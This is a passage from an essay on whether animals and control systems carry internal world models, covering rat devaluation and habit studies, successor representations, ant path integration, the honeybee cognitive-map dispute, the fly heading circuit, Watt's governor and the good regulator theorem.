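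In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Gerard Dawson ran an experiment close to the test with pellets and water. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for dry pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty, the rats favoured the chain only after they had drunk the solution while thirsty, though they could have drunk it somewhere else. The rats therefore had to find out by drinking that the solution relieved thirst (whether they had to feel the relief is a separate question), but they did not have to pull the chain again to connect it with that relief.

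### Explanations without expectation

Hull's account of foresight used only reflexes, and his followers could extend it to devaluation without assuming that the animal expects food. A rat that eats in a chamber chews and salivates there, and these responses become attached to whatever precedes the food. Soon the chamber alone sets off slight chewing movements, which Hull called anticipatory goal responses. The movements produce sensations, and because those sensations are present when pressing brings food, they come to trigger pressing. If the rat later eats a pellet and becomes ill, the sensations of chewing become attached to nausea. When the rat returns to the chamber, the slight chewing brings on faint nausea, which disrupts the pressing.

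This explains why a rat with an aversion presses less, but not why it matters which pellets it dislikes. Rats received both kinds of pellet in Adams and Dickinson's chamber, so the chamber should have set off anticipatory chewing for both, and an aversion to either should have reduced pressing about equally. A follower of Hull could reply that the sight of the lever came to set off one kind of chewing more than the other. Dickinson and others ruled this out in 1996 with a single pole that rats pushed left for one food and right for another. Rats that had been fed plenty of one food beforehand pushed less in the direction that had earned it, although they saw the same pole before pushing either way.

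Measurements also counted against Hull's theory. In the 1960s, experimenters recorded dogs' salivation while the dogs worked for food, and it often started after the pressing it was supposed to cause. A defender of Hull can place the anticipatory response in the brain, where it needs no visible movement. But an inner state that comes before the food, is specific to that food, and changes behaviour when that food loses its value has most of the features of an expectation in Tolman's sense.

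Dickinson thought his thirsty rats had combined two pieces of information, stored in something like sentences. In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau agrees that the rats made an inference but denies that they needed sentences for it. During training, sugar solution came before the relief of hunger, so it became a conditioned reinforcer and the rats acquired a desire for it. They also became disposed to pull the chain when they had that desire. Drinking the solution while thirsty then made thirst arouse the desire, which led them to pull the chain.

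Papineau's account can explain the experiment, but only if the rats desire sugar solution in particular. If pellets and solution had both satisfied a single desire for food, thirsty rats would have pressed the lever as often as they pulled the chain. His proposal is therefore about the form the information takes, and he says himself that the rats' dispositions represent facts about causes. Skinner would have objected to calling any of this a representation, since all the relevant events are in the rat's past. But pulling the chain had never relieved the rat's thirst, so a law that predicts its behaviour from its past has to connect the two through the sugar solution, the only link between them.

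### A stored forecast of what comes next

An animal can respond to a spoiled reward without a full model of its surroundings. Suppose it stores, for each action, how often it expects to visit every later state, with distant visits counting for less. Machine learning researchers call this list the successor representation. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, give the formula:

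value of *B* in *S* = sum, over every state *S*′, of *M*(*S*, *S*′, *B*) × *R*(*S*′)

*M* is the expected number of visits to *S*′ after doing *B* in *S*, and *R* is the reward found in *S*′. The animal learns *M* by moving around, with or without rewards, and corrects each estimate of *M* using its stored estimate for the next state. A change in *R* affects its next choice, because it multiplies *M* by the new reward when it chooses, but a change in the order of states affects its choices only after it has gone through the sequence again.

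Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to test people in 2017. Suppose room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which holds ten coins, while room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which holds one coin. After learning this, people started only from rooms 3 and 4. For some sequences, the coins had swapped places. For others, the coins had not moved, but room 3 now led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. In both cases people learned that room 3 had become the worse choice. The experimenters then asked people whether they would rather start in room 1 or room 2.

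| What the learner stores | Prefers room 2 after the coins move? | Prefers room 2 after the routes change? |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each starting room | No | No |
| The successor representation | Yes | No |
| A full model of which room leads where | Yes | Yes |

People changed their preference in both cases, but more reliably when the coins had moved. Neither the successor representation nor a full model predicts this by itself, and Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people use a mixture of the two. People may instead have had full models but remembered new routes less well than new rewards.

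Rats' latent learning also fits the successor representation in some detail. An old finding is that exploring a maze helps rats more if each visit ends where food will later appear than if they wander for the same length of time. Menezes and colleagues simulated a learner that showed the same effect, because its forecasts depend on how it moved while exploring. A comparison program that learned from replayed memories, without these forecasts, gained nothing extra from visits that ended at the goal. However, in the versions that ended at the goal, the modellers also replayed the goal state leading to itself, to imitate the time rats spend shut in the goal box. The learner failed without this, so some of its advantage may come from that choice.

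Latent learning and devaluation are weaker evidence for a world model than they first appeared, because a successor representation, which is a stored forecast of later states, could also explain them. They are still evidence for representation. The forecast can be wrong, as when the routes change, and it can serve any goal, because the animal can multiply it by the current value of each state.

### The two-step task

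Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a faster test for people in 2011. A player first chooses between two options. The left option leads to state X 70 per cent of the time and to state Y otherwise, and the right option has the opposite odds. In either state, the player makes another choice, which pays off with a probability that drifts slowly over the session.

The informative trials are those where a rare move leads to a reward. Suppose X and Y each seem worth 0.5, and the player goes left, lands unexpectedly in Y and wins, which raises Y's value to 0.6. A model-free player credits left with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based player values left at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so it switches to the right.

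A mixture of the two strategies fitted people's choices best, and individuals differed widely in how much they used each. Dolan and Dayan report that a demanding second task made people more model-free, and that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine, made them more model-based. Many researchers have since used the choice task to measure how much someone relies on planning.

Later work has made such scores hard to interpret. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a model-free learner could treat having just won in Y as a situation and learn to choose right in it, which looks exactly like planning. The successor representation also behaves like a full model here, because the odds linking options to states never change. Wouter Kool and colleagues found in 2016 that planning earns hardly any more money than the model-free strategy in the original version of the task, so people who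 don't plan may see no point in it.

Errors also occur in the other direction. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found that people given clearer instructions made almost entirely model-based choices, so some players who had looked model-free may have been planning with a mistaken idea of the game. Devaluation is a cleaner test in animals because it needs only one change in value and a comparison group.

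### When training turns an action into a habit

Adams found in 1982 that rats with enough practice keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. After he made the pellets unappealing, rats that had earned 100 of them pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. In *Investigating habits*, Smith and Graybiel (2014) call this persistence a defining mark of habit. They add that habits can form without long training if rewards come at varying intervals, which weakens the link between each press and its reward.

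Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than the amount of practice. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone, with a pellet earned during only about half the tones. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once they had acquired an aversion to the pellets, although another method had produced habits after about 360 rewarded presses. When the experimenters arranged for every tone to bring a pellet, a habit did form. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make the action goal-directed again.

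Most experiments identify a response as a habit if devaluing the outcome has no effect on it, but Turner and Balleine object that the animal may instead be confused. They therefore trained 20 rats with two signals, each of which showed which of two levers would earn a sugar pellet, and then gave half the rats an aversion to the pellets. In a test without reward, both groups pressed at similar rates and mostly on the lever that matched the signal, which confused rats would not have done. In a second experiment, they made one signal less reliable, and devaluation then reduced pressing during that signal but not during the other.

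Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, produced habits in mice by varying only the length of training. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, and spent either two or seven days on the final schedule. Before a test without rewards, they drank their fill of the flavour they had worked for or, on another day, of the other flavour. Mice with two days on that schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. Mice with seven days pressed the same amount on both days. In another test, a drink came every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which delayed it. The mice with longer training pressed more and got fewer drinks.

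In mice with seven days of training, the team then silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits. These mice pressed less for the flavour they had just filled up on and stopped pressing when pressing delayed the drink. They had the same history of reward as the mice whose striatum worked normally, so that history alone cannot explain the difference. The selection-and-learning account describes the behaviour of overtrained mice well, but the habit had evidently not erased their knowledge of what the lever brings, and that knowledge can control their behaviour again.

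### Trouble producing habits in people

People should form habits in the same way, but experimenters have struggled to make them do so. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported one success in 2009. Volunteers pressed keys for two snacks and then ate one of them until they wanted no more. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing.

More training made no difference in any of the five experiments in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to either wrist, with two or 33 practice trials for each signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Two of the experiments repeated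 Tricomi's task.

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack after either amount of training, and the researchers proposed that one day was enough to form a habit. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that the snack had never really lost its value, because participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned and that they could save it for later.

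They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars worth money. After one or three days of training, participants saw a message that one of the two would now cost them money. Among the 107 students analysed, both groups pressed much less for that picture. The statistical method that had classified most of the earlier participants as insensitive to devaluation now put 71 students in the group that adjusted strongly. These were 31 of the 55 with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days, so if anything, more practice made people more flexible.

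The 36 who adjusted less also rated the devalued picture as less unpleasant. In the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, too, people whose liking for the snack fell less changed their behaviour less. Some apparent habits were therefore probably goal-directed actions towards something the person still wanted. The correlations are modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so weak devaluation may not explain every such case. People show habits when they have to answer very quickly, but the same people respond correctly when given more time.

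In animal experiments too, continued pressing is evidence of habit only if the rat dislikes the food, so Turner and Balleine followed their test with one that delivered pellets. In that second test, the rats with the aversion pressed less and left more of the pellets they earned uneaten.

### Results that would favour each side

After little training, rats and mice work less for a food they now refuse when offered it, so it is no longer plausible that reward only strengthens responses. The strongest evidence for the selection-and-learning account would be animals that refuse the food but work for it as hard as animals that like it, after brief training as well as long. Someone who holds that a history of reward explains everything can still say that the history includes the illness that put the animal off the food. To support that claim, they would need a learning rule that predicts the rat's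 choice in advance without storing what each action leads to.

The strongest support for the representational account would come from animals that learn, starting partway along a route, that it now leads somewhere else, and then act differently at its beginning. Neither stored action values nor the successor representation predicts this change without further experience of the whole route.

Devaluation could also help settle the argument over whether ravens plan. An experimenter could teach a raven to exchange a token for one food and to use a tool to get another, then make it averse to the first food. The raven would then choose between the token and the tool, but could use the chosen object only later. Lind's chaining model predicts that the raven will take the token as readily as before. If the raven foresees the exchange, it should take the tool on the first trial.

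## Finding the way: maps and simpler substitutes

Psychologists have looked for world models mostly in animals that have to find their way. This research began with Tolman's proposal that rats carry something like a map. A map should let an animal take a good route that it has never taken before, and so has never been rewarded for taking. But an animal without a map can sometimes find such a route too, by keeping track of its own movements or by remembering what places look like.

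### Turns, sums and maps

One way for an ant that has found a dead beetle some way from its nest to get home is to make a learned series of turns, each in response to a landmark. *Animal navigation without mental representation* gives the example of turning left at a big oak tree and then going straight on to a face-shaped rock, which a traveller can do without knowing that she is on a particular route. The chaining model could produce this behaviour, because each landmark is a state with its own rewarded response. This method works only on routes the animal has learned.

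The ant could also keep a running sum of its movements, which biologists call path integration:

distance east of the nest = sum, over every leg, of *d* × sin θ

distance north of the nest = sum, over every leg, of *d* × cos θ

Here *d* is the length of a straight leg and θ is its compass direction, measured clockwise from north. Suppose the ant walks 10 m north, 28 m north-east and 20 m east.

| Leg | Adds to east | Adds to north | Total east | Total north | Way home |
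|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m north | 0 m | 10 m | 0 m | 10 m | 10 m, due south |
| 28 m north-east | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m | 30 m | 36 m, 34° west of south |
| 20 m east | 20 m | 0 m | 40 m | 30 m | 50 m, 53° west of south |

The ant has walked 58 m and can go straight home in 50 m over ground it has never crossed. It has to store only the two totals, not the individual legs of its journey. If someone carried it 30 m east, the totals would stay the same, and it would finish its run 30 m east of the nest.

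A map holds more than this. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, most investigators agree that a map requires at least several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two of them. Suppose the ant's map also contains a seed pile 20 m west and 30 m north of the nest. The ant could work out that the pile is 60 m due west of the beetle, and walk straight from the beetle to the pile. If someone moved the ant to another familiar spot, it could recognise the spot and set a new course.

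Researchers long took such shortcuts as proof of a map, but *Navigating space and the developing mind* says that, strictly speaking, those Tolman's rats took did not prove one. In a 1996 review, Andrew Bennett listed three other explanations for apparent shortcuts. The animal may have taken the route before, may be using path integration, or may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and head for it. In later experiments, rats mostly failed to use a shortcut unless they had already explored it.

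### A turn or a place

*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a plus-shaped maze that Tolman's laboratory built in the 1940s to find out whether rats learn turns or places. Rats started from the north arm on some trials and from the south arm on others. For some rats the food was always in the same arm, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other. For others a right turn always led to food, so the food was in the west arm when they started from the north and in the east arm when they started from the south. Rats learned the fixed place much faster than the fixed turn, as Tolman expected. Hull's followers expected the opposite, and other laboratories soon got that result.

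In another version, the rat can learn either a turn or a place. It always starts in the north arm and always finds food in the west arm, so turning right and going west both work. The experimenter then starts the rat in the south arm. A rat that has learned a turn goes right, into the empty east arm, while a rat that has learned a place goes left, into the west arm.

Most rats go to the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot of it. They are also more likely to repeat the turn when they are stressed or when the room has few objects to see. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats are by nature neither place learners nor response learners, and use whatever cues are available. Later brain research supported him by showing that place learning relies mainly on the hippocampus, while learned turns rely on the dorsolateral striatum, the region whose silencing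 made overtrained mice sensitive again to the value of their reward. Learned turns therefore seem to be habits in the sense of the devaluation experiments.

Rats also learn a fixed turn more slowly when there are objects around the maze. Goodman suggests that the rats form a map anyway and keep going back to where they last found food. This counts against the idea that reward strengthens only turns, but going to a place does not require a map. In one early version, the only thing visible outside the maze was a reflective disc, and a rat could have learned to run towards it. Later versions put many objects around the maze, but a rat could still choose the arm whose view looked most like the one it remembered.

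### Ants on stilts

*Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports that desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food up to 1,200 m from the nest on featureless saltpans and then run straight back. They get their direction mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky. It was unclear how they measured distance until Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether they count steps.

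The team trained ants to walk 10 m along a channel from the nest to a feeder. They caught the ants there, lengthened some ants' legs by gluing on pig bristles, and cut others' legs shorter. Each ant then got a piece of food and started home in a longer channel parallel to the first. An ant that thinks it has reached its nest but cannot find it turns round and searches back and forth. The table gives the middle of the search area for 25 ants in each group.

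| Legs | Legs changed at the feeder | Legs already changed on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

If an ant takes about 750 normal strides to cover 10 m, then 750 strides on stilts will carry it well past the nest. Once back at the nest, the ants later walked out to the feeder on their altered legs. On the return trip they searched for the nest in roughly the right place, because their strides were the same length in both directions.

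The ant's total meets three of the four conditions for representation well. It is about a nest the ant cannot see. It can be wrong, and when it is, the ant's behaviour goes wrong by about the amount the error predicts. It also seems to guide the ant because it normally corresponds to the distance home. Whether it serves more than one goal is less clear.

Selection explains why ants can count steps, but the ant's history of reward does not explain where it searched, because no ant had ever found its nest 15 m along a channel. A follower of Skinner could answer that the outward steps are also part of the ant's history, so a law could connect them directly to where it stops. That is true, but the law would be the vector sum of the outward steps, and something in the ant has to keep the running total from one step to the next.

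### Bees in the wrong place

Honeybees are the most disputed case. Foragers learn to fly between the hive and a feeder. If an experimenter catches one at the feeder and releases it elsewhere, it often flies in the direction that would have led from the feeder to the hive. When this fails to bring it home, it changes course and heads more or less directly for the hive. On the map account, the bee has by then recognised where it is and read a new course off its map.

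Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, had modelled a simpler possibility. Their artificial network performs path integration and stores separate memories of landmarks, with no map connecting them. A bee that worked this way could store the direction and distance home from each familiar landmark. When lost, it would average the stored directions and distances for the landmarks it could see.

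Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, pointed out that these instructions depend on the sun. A bee must know the time of day to use the sun as a compass, so a bee whose internal clock is wrong should misread them all. If it flew the right distance but 60° off course, it would end up about as far from the hive as it started. The team slowed some bees' clocks with six hours of general anaesthesia, released them in an open field, and tracked them with radar.

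The anaesthetised bees first flew in a direction that differed from the other bees' by about 60° on average. After they changed course, they flew home as accurately and as quickly as the others. Of the 24 anaesthetised bees, 19 reached the hive, as did 11 of the 13 others. In a second experiment, beside a row of bushes, 10 of 12 anaesthetised bees and 7 of 8 others got home, and the anaesthetised bees headed the right way from the start. The results make a severe impairment unlikely, but the groups were small, and the team's statistics hardly distinguish between no effect and a loss of up to 20 per cent.

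In their letter *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett and eleven other specialists in insect navigation (2014) objected that Cheeseman and colleagues had considered only one alternative to a cognitive map. An insect can also find its way without a compass or a map, by remembering what its surroundings looked like when it faced its goal. From a new position, it turns until its current view best matches the remembered one, then moves forward.

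Cheung and colleagues rebuilt the skyline at the site on a computer, at roughly the resolution of a bee's eye. They compared the view from the feeder towards the hive with the view in each direction, in steps of 2°, from the two release points of the second experiment. At both points the best match lay close to the direction of the hive. They also suggested that anaesthesia had wiped out the bees' memory of the way home instead of shifting their clocks. The direction attributed to a clock shift happened to point towards the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 anaesthetised bees in the first experiment flew there first.

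The letter is convincing about the second experiment but less so about the first, in which the skyline rose no more than 2° above the horizon. The bees in the first experiment would have had to match patterns on the ground, which Cheung and colleagues think possible but did not test. Fred Dyer, who signed the letter, told Scientific American that the experiment was good evidence that bees do not navigate by adding vectors tied to the sun, but did not convince him that they have a map. In the letter, he and his co-signers doubted even the evidence against adding vectors.

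The dispute remains unsettled. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, a 2023 review, maintains that ground structures guided the anaesthetised bees because the bees had learned how those structures related to the hive. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can keep several home vectors in long-term memory and recall the right one at a familiar place. They see this as a possible basis for a vector map, which consists of several known points and the vectors between them. Such a map need not put the whole area into one coordinate system. An animal that could add these vectors could take new shortcuts, so a shortcut would no longer show that it had a full map.

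Other recent findings are easier to explain with vectors and remembered views. *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025) reports that bees still followed their vector to the food after a tunnel had forced them to set off in a different direction. In 2026 a team at the University of Freiburg used a drone to follow honeybees between their hive and food about 120 m away. According to a press release on the German science news service idw, each bee repeated its own route along landmarks very precisely. A bee with a map might also have a favourite route, as commuters do, so these repeated routes are weak evidence against maps.

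The way insects remember views is stronger evidence. *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* (2026) notes that ants, wasps and bees recognise a view only when they face the way they faced before. Ants dragging a heavy piece of food backwards no longer recognise a familiar route. An animal using a map would presumably not have this problem, as long as it could recognise the landmarks.

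Using a remembered view takes little computing, but a detailed map takes a lot. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* (2026) mentions a tiny flying robot that needs 500 kilobytes of memory to navigate by map in an area of 4 by 5 metres, whereas honeybees fly several kilometres from the hive. Where both methods get a bee home equally reliably, selection would tend to favour the one that needs less computing, so vectors and views are the more likely explanation for now. A fair test would release bees where the best match to any stored view points in a different direction from the hive.

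If bees have no map, that supports the selection-and-learning account less than it might seem, because stored views and home vectors are also inner states that seem to stand for things outside the bee. A bee that has been moved can go the wrong way by following them.

### Moving a mouse's sense of place

Neuroscientists can look for a map in the animal's brain. In the 1970s John O'Keefe found cells in the rat's hippocampus that each fire when the rat is in a particular place, and he and Lynn Nadel argued that these place cells form Tolman's map. Grid cells, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each fire at many points that form a triangular lattice, and may help with path integration. *A consistent map in the medial entorhinal cortex supports spatial memory* found that mice that learned a track well had more consistent activity in this region from run to run than mice that learned it badly.

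Such correlations do not show that the animal uses the cells to find its way. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does by changing the cells' activity and watching what mice did. The mice ran along a two-metre virtual track with their heads held still. To get sugar water, they had to stop in an unmarked reward zone and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial.

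The team recorded about 600 cells in each session, about 140 of them place cells. They had made the cells sensitive to light, so they could switch on chosen ones with a laser. As the mouse passed the middle of the track, the team activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone, and about 15 of these responded on average. The mice began to lick before they reached the zone. They did not lick more when the team activated cells that normally fired at the start of the track, or a larger number of cells that were not place cells.

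Cells that normally fire while a mouse is licking may simply trigger licking, but the effect of activating cells for the start of the track is harder to explain this way. When the team activated these cells in the middle of the track, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when the team activated reward-zone cells, and in these overshoots they licked less inside the zone. They behaved as though they had further to go, and they did so after the laser had been switched off.

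The mice might also have overshot because they were confused, since the laser disturbed the wider network. Afterwards many place cells fired at different points on the track, and mice that had received reward-zone stimulation licked less in the real reward zone. However, activating cells that were not place cells caused no such overshooting, even though more cells responded. The evidence that place cells help to control where a mouse acts is therefore good, but it comes from only seven or eight mice for each kind of place cell.

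### A compass in a fly

The fruit fly provides a clearer case, because its sense of direction depends on a small and well-mapped circuit. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a group of neurons that extend into a doughnut-shaped region of the fly's brain. At any moment, activity is concentrated in one part of the ring, forming a "bump" that moves round the ring when the fly turns. The bump moves even in darkness, because other neurons signal how fast the fly is turning and push the bump along.

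In light, landmarks also correct the bump's position. *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (2025) illustrates how adjustable connections determine which part of the ring corresponds to which direction of a landmark. So the cells at a given point on the ring need not always stand for north, but neighbouring points stand for neighbouring directions.

The fly also needs a goal. *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal* (2024) describes flies that walked at a constant angle to a bright bar. As they walked, the heading bump and a second bump, in another set of cells, both held steady. To tell the two apart, the experimenters suddenly rotated the virtual surroundings by 90°. The heading bump followed the rotation, while the second stayed at the angle the fly had been keeping. The experimenters also made the flies walk in a chosen direction by activating one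 part of the second set of cells.

Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, worked out how the circuit compares heading with goal. Three groups of cells receive copies of the heading signal, rotated by about 120° from one another. In a simplified version, two of the groups respond as follows:

right-turning cells = cos(goal − heading − 60°)

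left-turning cells = cos(goal − heading + 60°)

If the goal is east (90°) and the fly is heading east, both groups respond at 0.5 and the fly goes straight. If the heading signal is 60°, the right-turning cells respond at 0.87 and the left-turning cells at 0, so the fly turns right. The difference between the two groups is always 1.73 × sin(goal − heading). It is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, where the third group of cells makes the steering stronger.

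If the circuit works this way, moving the heading bump while the fly is walking straight should make the fly turn to correct an error it has not made. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) reports this result. The experimenters briefly stimulated the neurons that push the bump, which made it jump. When it jumped clockwise, as it would during a left turn, the fly typically turned right, and when it jumped the other way, the fly turned left. In 40 per cent of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it had started. The correction was often inexact, but it was in the predicted direction.

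Mammals have direction cells too. Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Build a Sense of Direction* (2026) describes recordings from these cells in bats exploring a remote island off Tanzania.

### Structure or mere dynamics

Defenders of representation regard these circuits as among their best evidence. Cheeseman and colleagues, who include the psychologist Charles Gallistel, argue that a map is far removed from sensory input, so an animal that has one must compute it and store it in symbols. The fly's compass is much simpler than a map, but it fits Ramsey's idea of an inner structure that stands in for an outer one, because the order of positions on the ring matches the order of directions in the world. The system also uses this match, since pushing the bump a little further for each further turn gives the right heading only if the two orders agree. The toad's brain does not use the map-like layout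 of its T5-2 cells in this way.

Robinson's experiment on mice gives less support to this structural reading. Activating the cells for one place produced behaviour suited to that place, which would also happen if each group of cells were a separate detector. The experiment did not test whether mice use the relations among place cells to work out a route.

Critics can describe the whole fly circuit without mentioning what it stands for. On a dynamical account like Chemero's, the ring is a network that can hold one bump at any position, turning signals push the bump, and the difference between two sets of cells turns the fly. Moving the bump disturbs the system, which then settles back. On this view, calling one variable in the equations "heading" adds nothing. *Animal navigation without mental representation* treats homing as the exercise of skills and argues that cognitive maps are controversial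 partly because it is unclear in what sense they represent.

The equations predict the fly's turn, but they leave out why the circuit is useful to the fly. Keeping a bump still helps the fly only if the bump's position normally corresponds to the direction the fly is facing. In darkness, with no outside cues to its direction, the fly depends entirely on that correspondence. The heading signal also leads to different turns when the goal is different, so no single response defines what the signal does. A critic can accept all this and still say that the correspondence belongs to the circuit's history and surroundings, which is roughly Egan's position on the toad.

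The view that inner states add nothing to an account based on an animal's history is harder to defend. Someone who knew every turn and reward in the fly's past would have predicted that it would keep walking straight, but the stimulation made it turn. Skinner could have treated the stimulation as one more event acting on the animal, and predicted the turn from experience with other stimulated flies. But to predict which way a fly will turn after an untested jump in the bump, he would need to know where the bump was, where it went and where the fly was trying to go.

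## Whether a good controller must contain a model

The fly stays on course by comparing its heading with its goal, and its brain has a separate signal for each. A steam engine's governor does a similar job with a much simpler mechanism. James Watt fitted the device to his engines in the late 1780s to keep their speed nearly constant whatever work they were doing. The engine's flywheel turned a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine sped up, the arms swung up and out, and a linkage partly closed the valve that let in steam. When it slowed down, the arms dropped and the valve opened.

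In 1995 van Gelder used Watt's governor to question whether control needs representations. He compared it with a device that measures the engine's speed, subtracts the desired speed, calculates a change in steam pressure and then adjusts the valve. Each step in that device passes a number that represents something to the next. The governor has no such steps, because the engine's speed continuously moves the arms while the arms change the speed. The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because the valve can be adjusted to suit the speed only through that angle.

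When the engine runs steadily, each speed does have its own angle. The arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical for which

cos θ = *g* ÷ (*l* × ω²)

*g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the length of the arms and ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. Arms half a metre long hang at about 60° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and at about 54° when it turns 55 times. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind and the formula fails. This was one of van Gelder's reasons for rejecting talk of representation.

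The governor's arms do about as well as the toad's T5-2 cells on the four questions for judging a representation. They respond only to the present speed and serve a single goal, though their angle can be wrong if a joint sticks. Even if Bechtel is right that the angle represents the speed, the governor has no world model, because nothing in it predicts what opening the valve wider would do.

### Robots that look instead of remembering

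Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought much more complicated machines could also do without models. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) he wrote that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and includes every detail, so a robot that senses it in the right way and often enough doesn't need a copy.

Brooks's robot Allen treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, with nearer objects pushing harder, and moved in the direction of the total force. It sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved away without hitting anything. Two toy cars called Tom and Jerry each had four sensors that signalled only whether something was near. Their program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer of the program drew a car towards moving objects and another stopped it before a collision, so it followed things at a distance, although neither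 layer had that goal.

These robots are good evidence that behaviour can look purposeful without a world model. They are weaker evidence about tasks where the important things are out of sight. Allen's top layer, which made it head for distant places, had to keep track of how far the robot had travelled, because the lower layers kept pushing it off course. The crows that chose a tool for an apparatus in another compartment could not see the apparatus while choosing. Brooks did not rule out every kind of representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his best-known paper, quotes his later statement that his robots could have "partial models of the world".

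### The good regulator theorem

Twenty years before *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Conant and Ashby (1970) published an apparent proof of the opposite view in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. They considered a regulator and a system that jointly produce outcomes. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The system includes the bird's flight and the wind, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same and highest when all outcomes are equally common.

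The proof first shows that an optimal regulator always gets the same outcome from the same state of the system. Suppose that on cold days a heating regulator sometimes brings a room to 20° and sometimes to 22°. If on those days it always produced whichever temperature is more common overall, the entropy of the outcomes would be lower, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can still choose at random between actions that have the same outcome, such as turning on a gas heater or an electric heater when either would bring the room to 20°. Keeping only one of these actions for each state gives a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system. Conant and Ashby count a regulator with such a rule as a model of the system.

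Conant and Ashby proved something only about the simplest optimal regulators. They admitted that others could be just as successful without being models, and dismissed these as "unnecessarily complex", but their title leaves out the qualification. Their sense of "model" is also very weak, since a rule that assigns the same action to every state can count as one. If closed shutters kept a room at 20° in all weathers, the simplest optimal regulator would keep them closed, and it would count as a model of the weather. A heater stuck at full power that kept the room at a constant 40° would also be optimal, because the criterion is entropy, which measures how much outcomes vary and not whether anyone wants them.

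Conant and Ashby concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be successful and efficient. Their proof does not support this, since a rule that links each situation to one response could be a set of reflexes.

Their distinction between responding to an error and responding to its cause is more useful. When a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the blood has to cool first. If ice-cold air blows past the cow, however, its skin detects the cold and its nervous system warms the blood before it can cool. Watt's governor can only correct errors, and does so imperfectly. If the engine has to do more work, it needs more steam, so the valve must stay wider open. The arms must then hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little more slowly than before.

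### How a bacterium gets back to its resting rate

Control engineers showed in the 1970s that, to cancel a whole class of disturbances exactly and to keep doing so when details of the system change, a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. This result, the internal model principle, is the rigorous counterpart of Conant and Ashby's theorem, according to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025). The principle holds for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up. For other systems it needs further assumptions.

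The simplest kind of disturbance moves to a new level and stays there, like a lasting increase in an engine's load. A quantity that keeps its value generates such a disturbance, so the controller needs an inner quantity that also keeps its value, and changes only while there is an error to correct. A running total of past errors does this. Engineers use the term "integral feedback" for control based on such a total.

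*E. coli* controls its swimming in this way. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Receptors on its surface control how often it tumbles. A rise in an attractive chemical, such as the amino acid aspartate, makes the receptors less active, and the cell tumbles less. Within seconds or minutes it returns to its old tumbling rate, even though the aspartate is still there.

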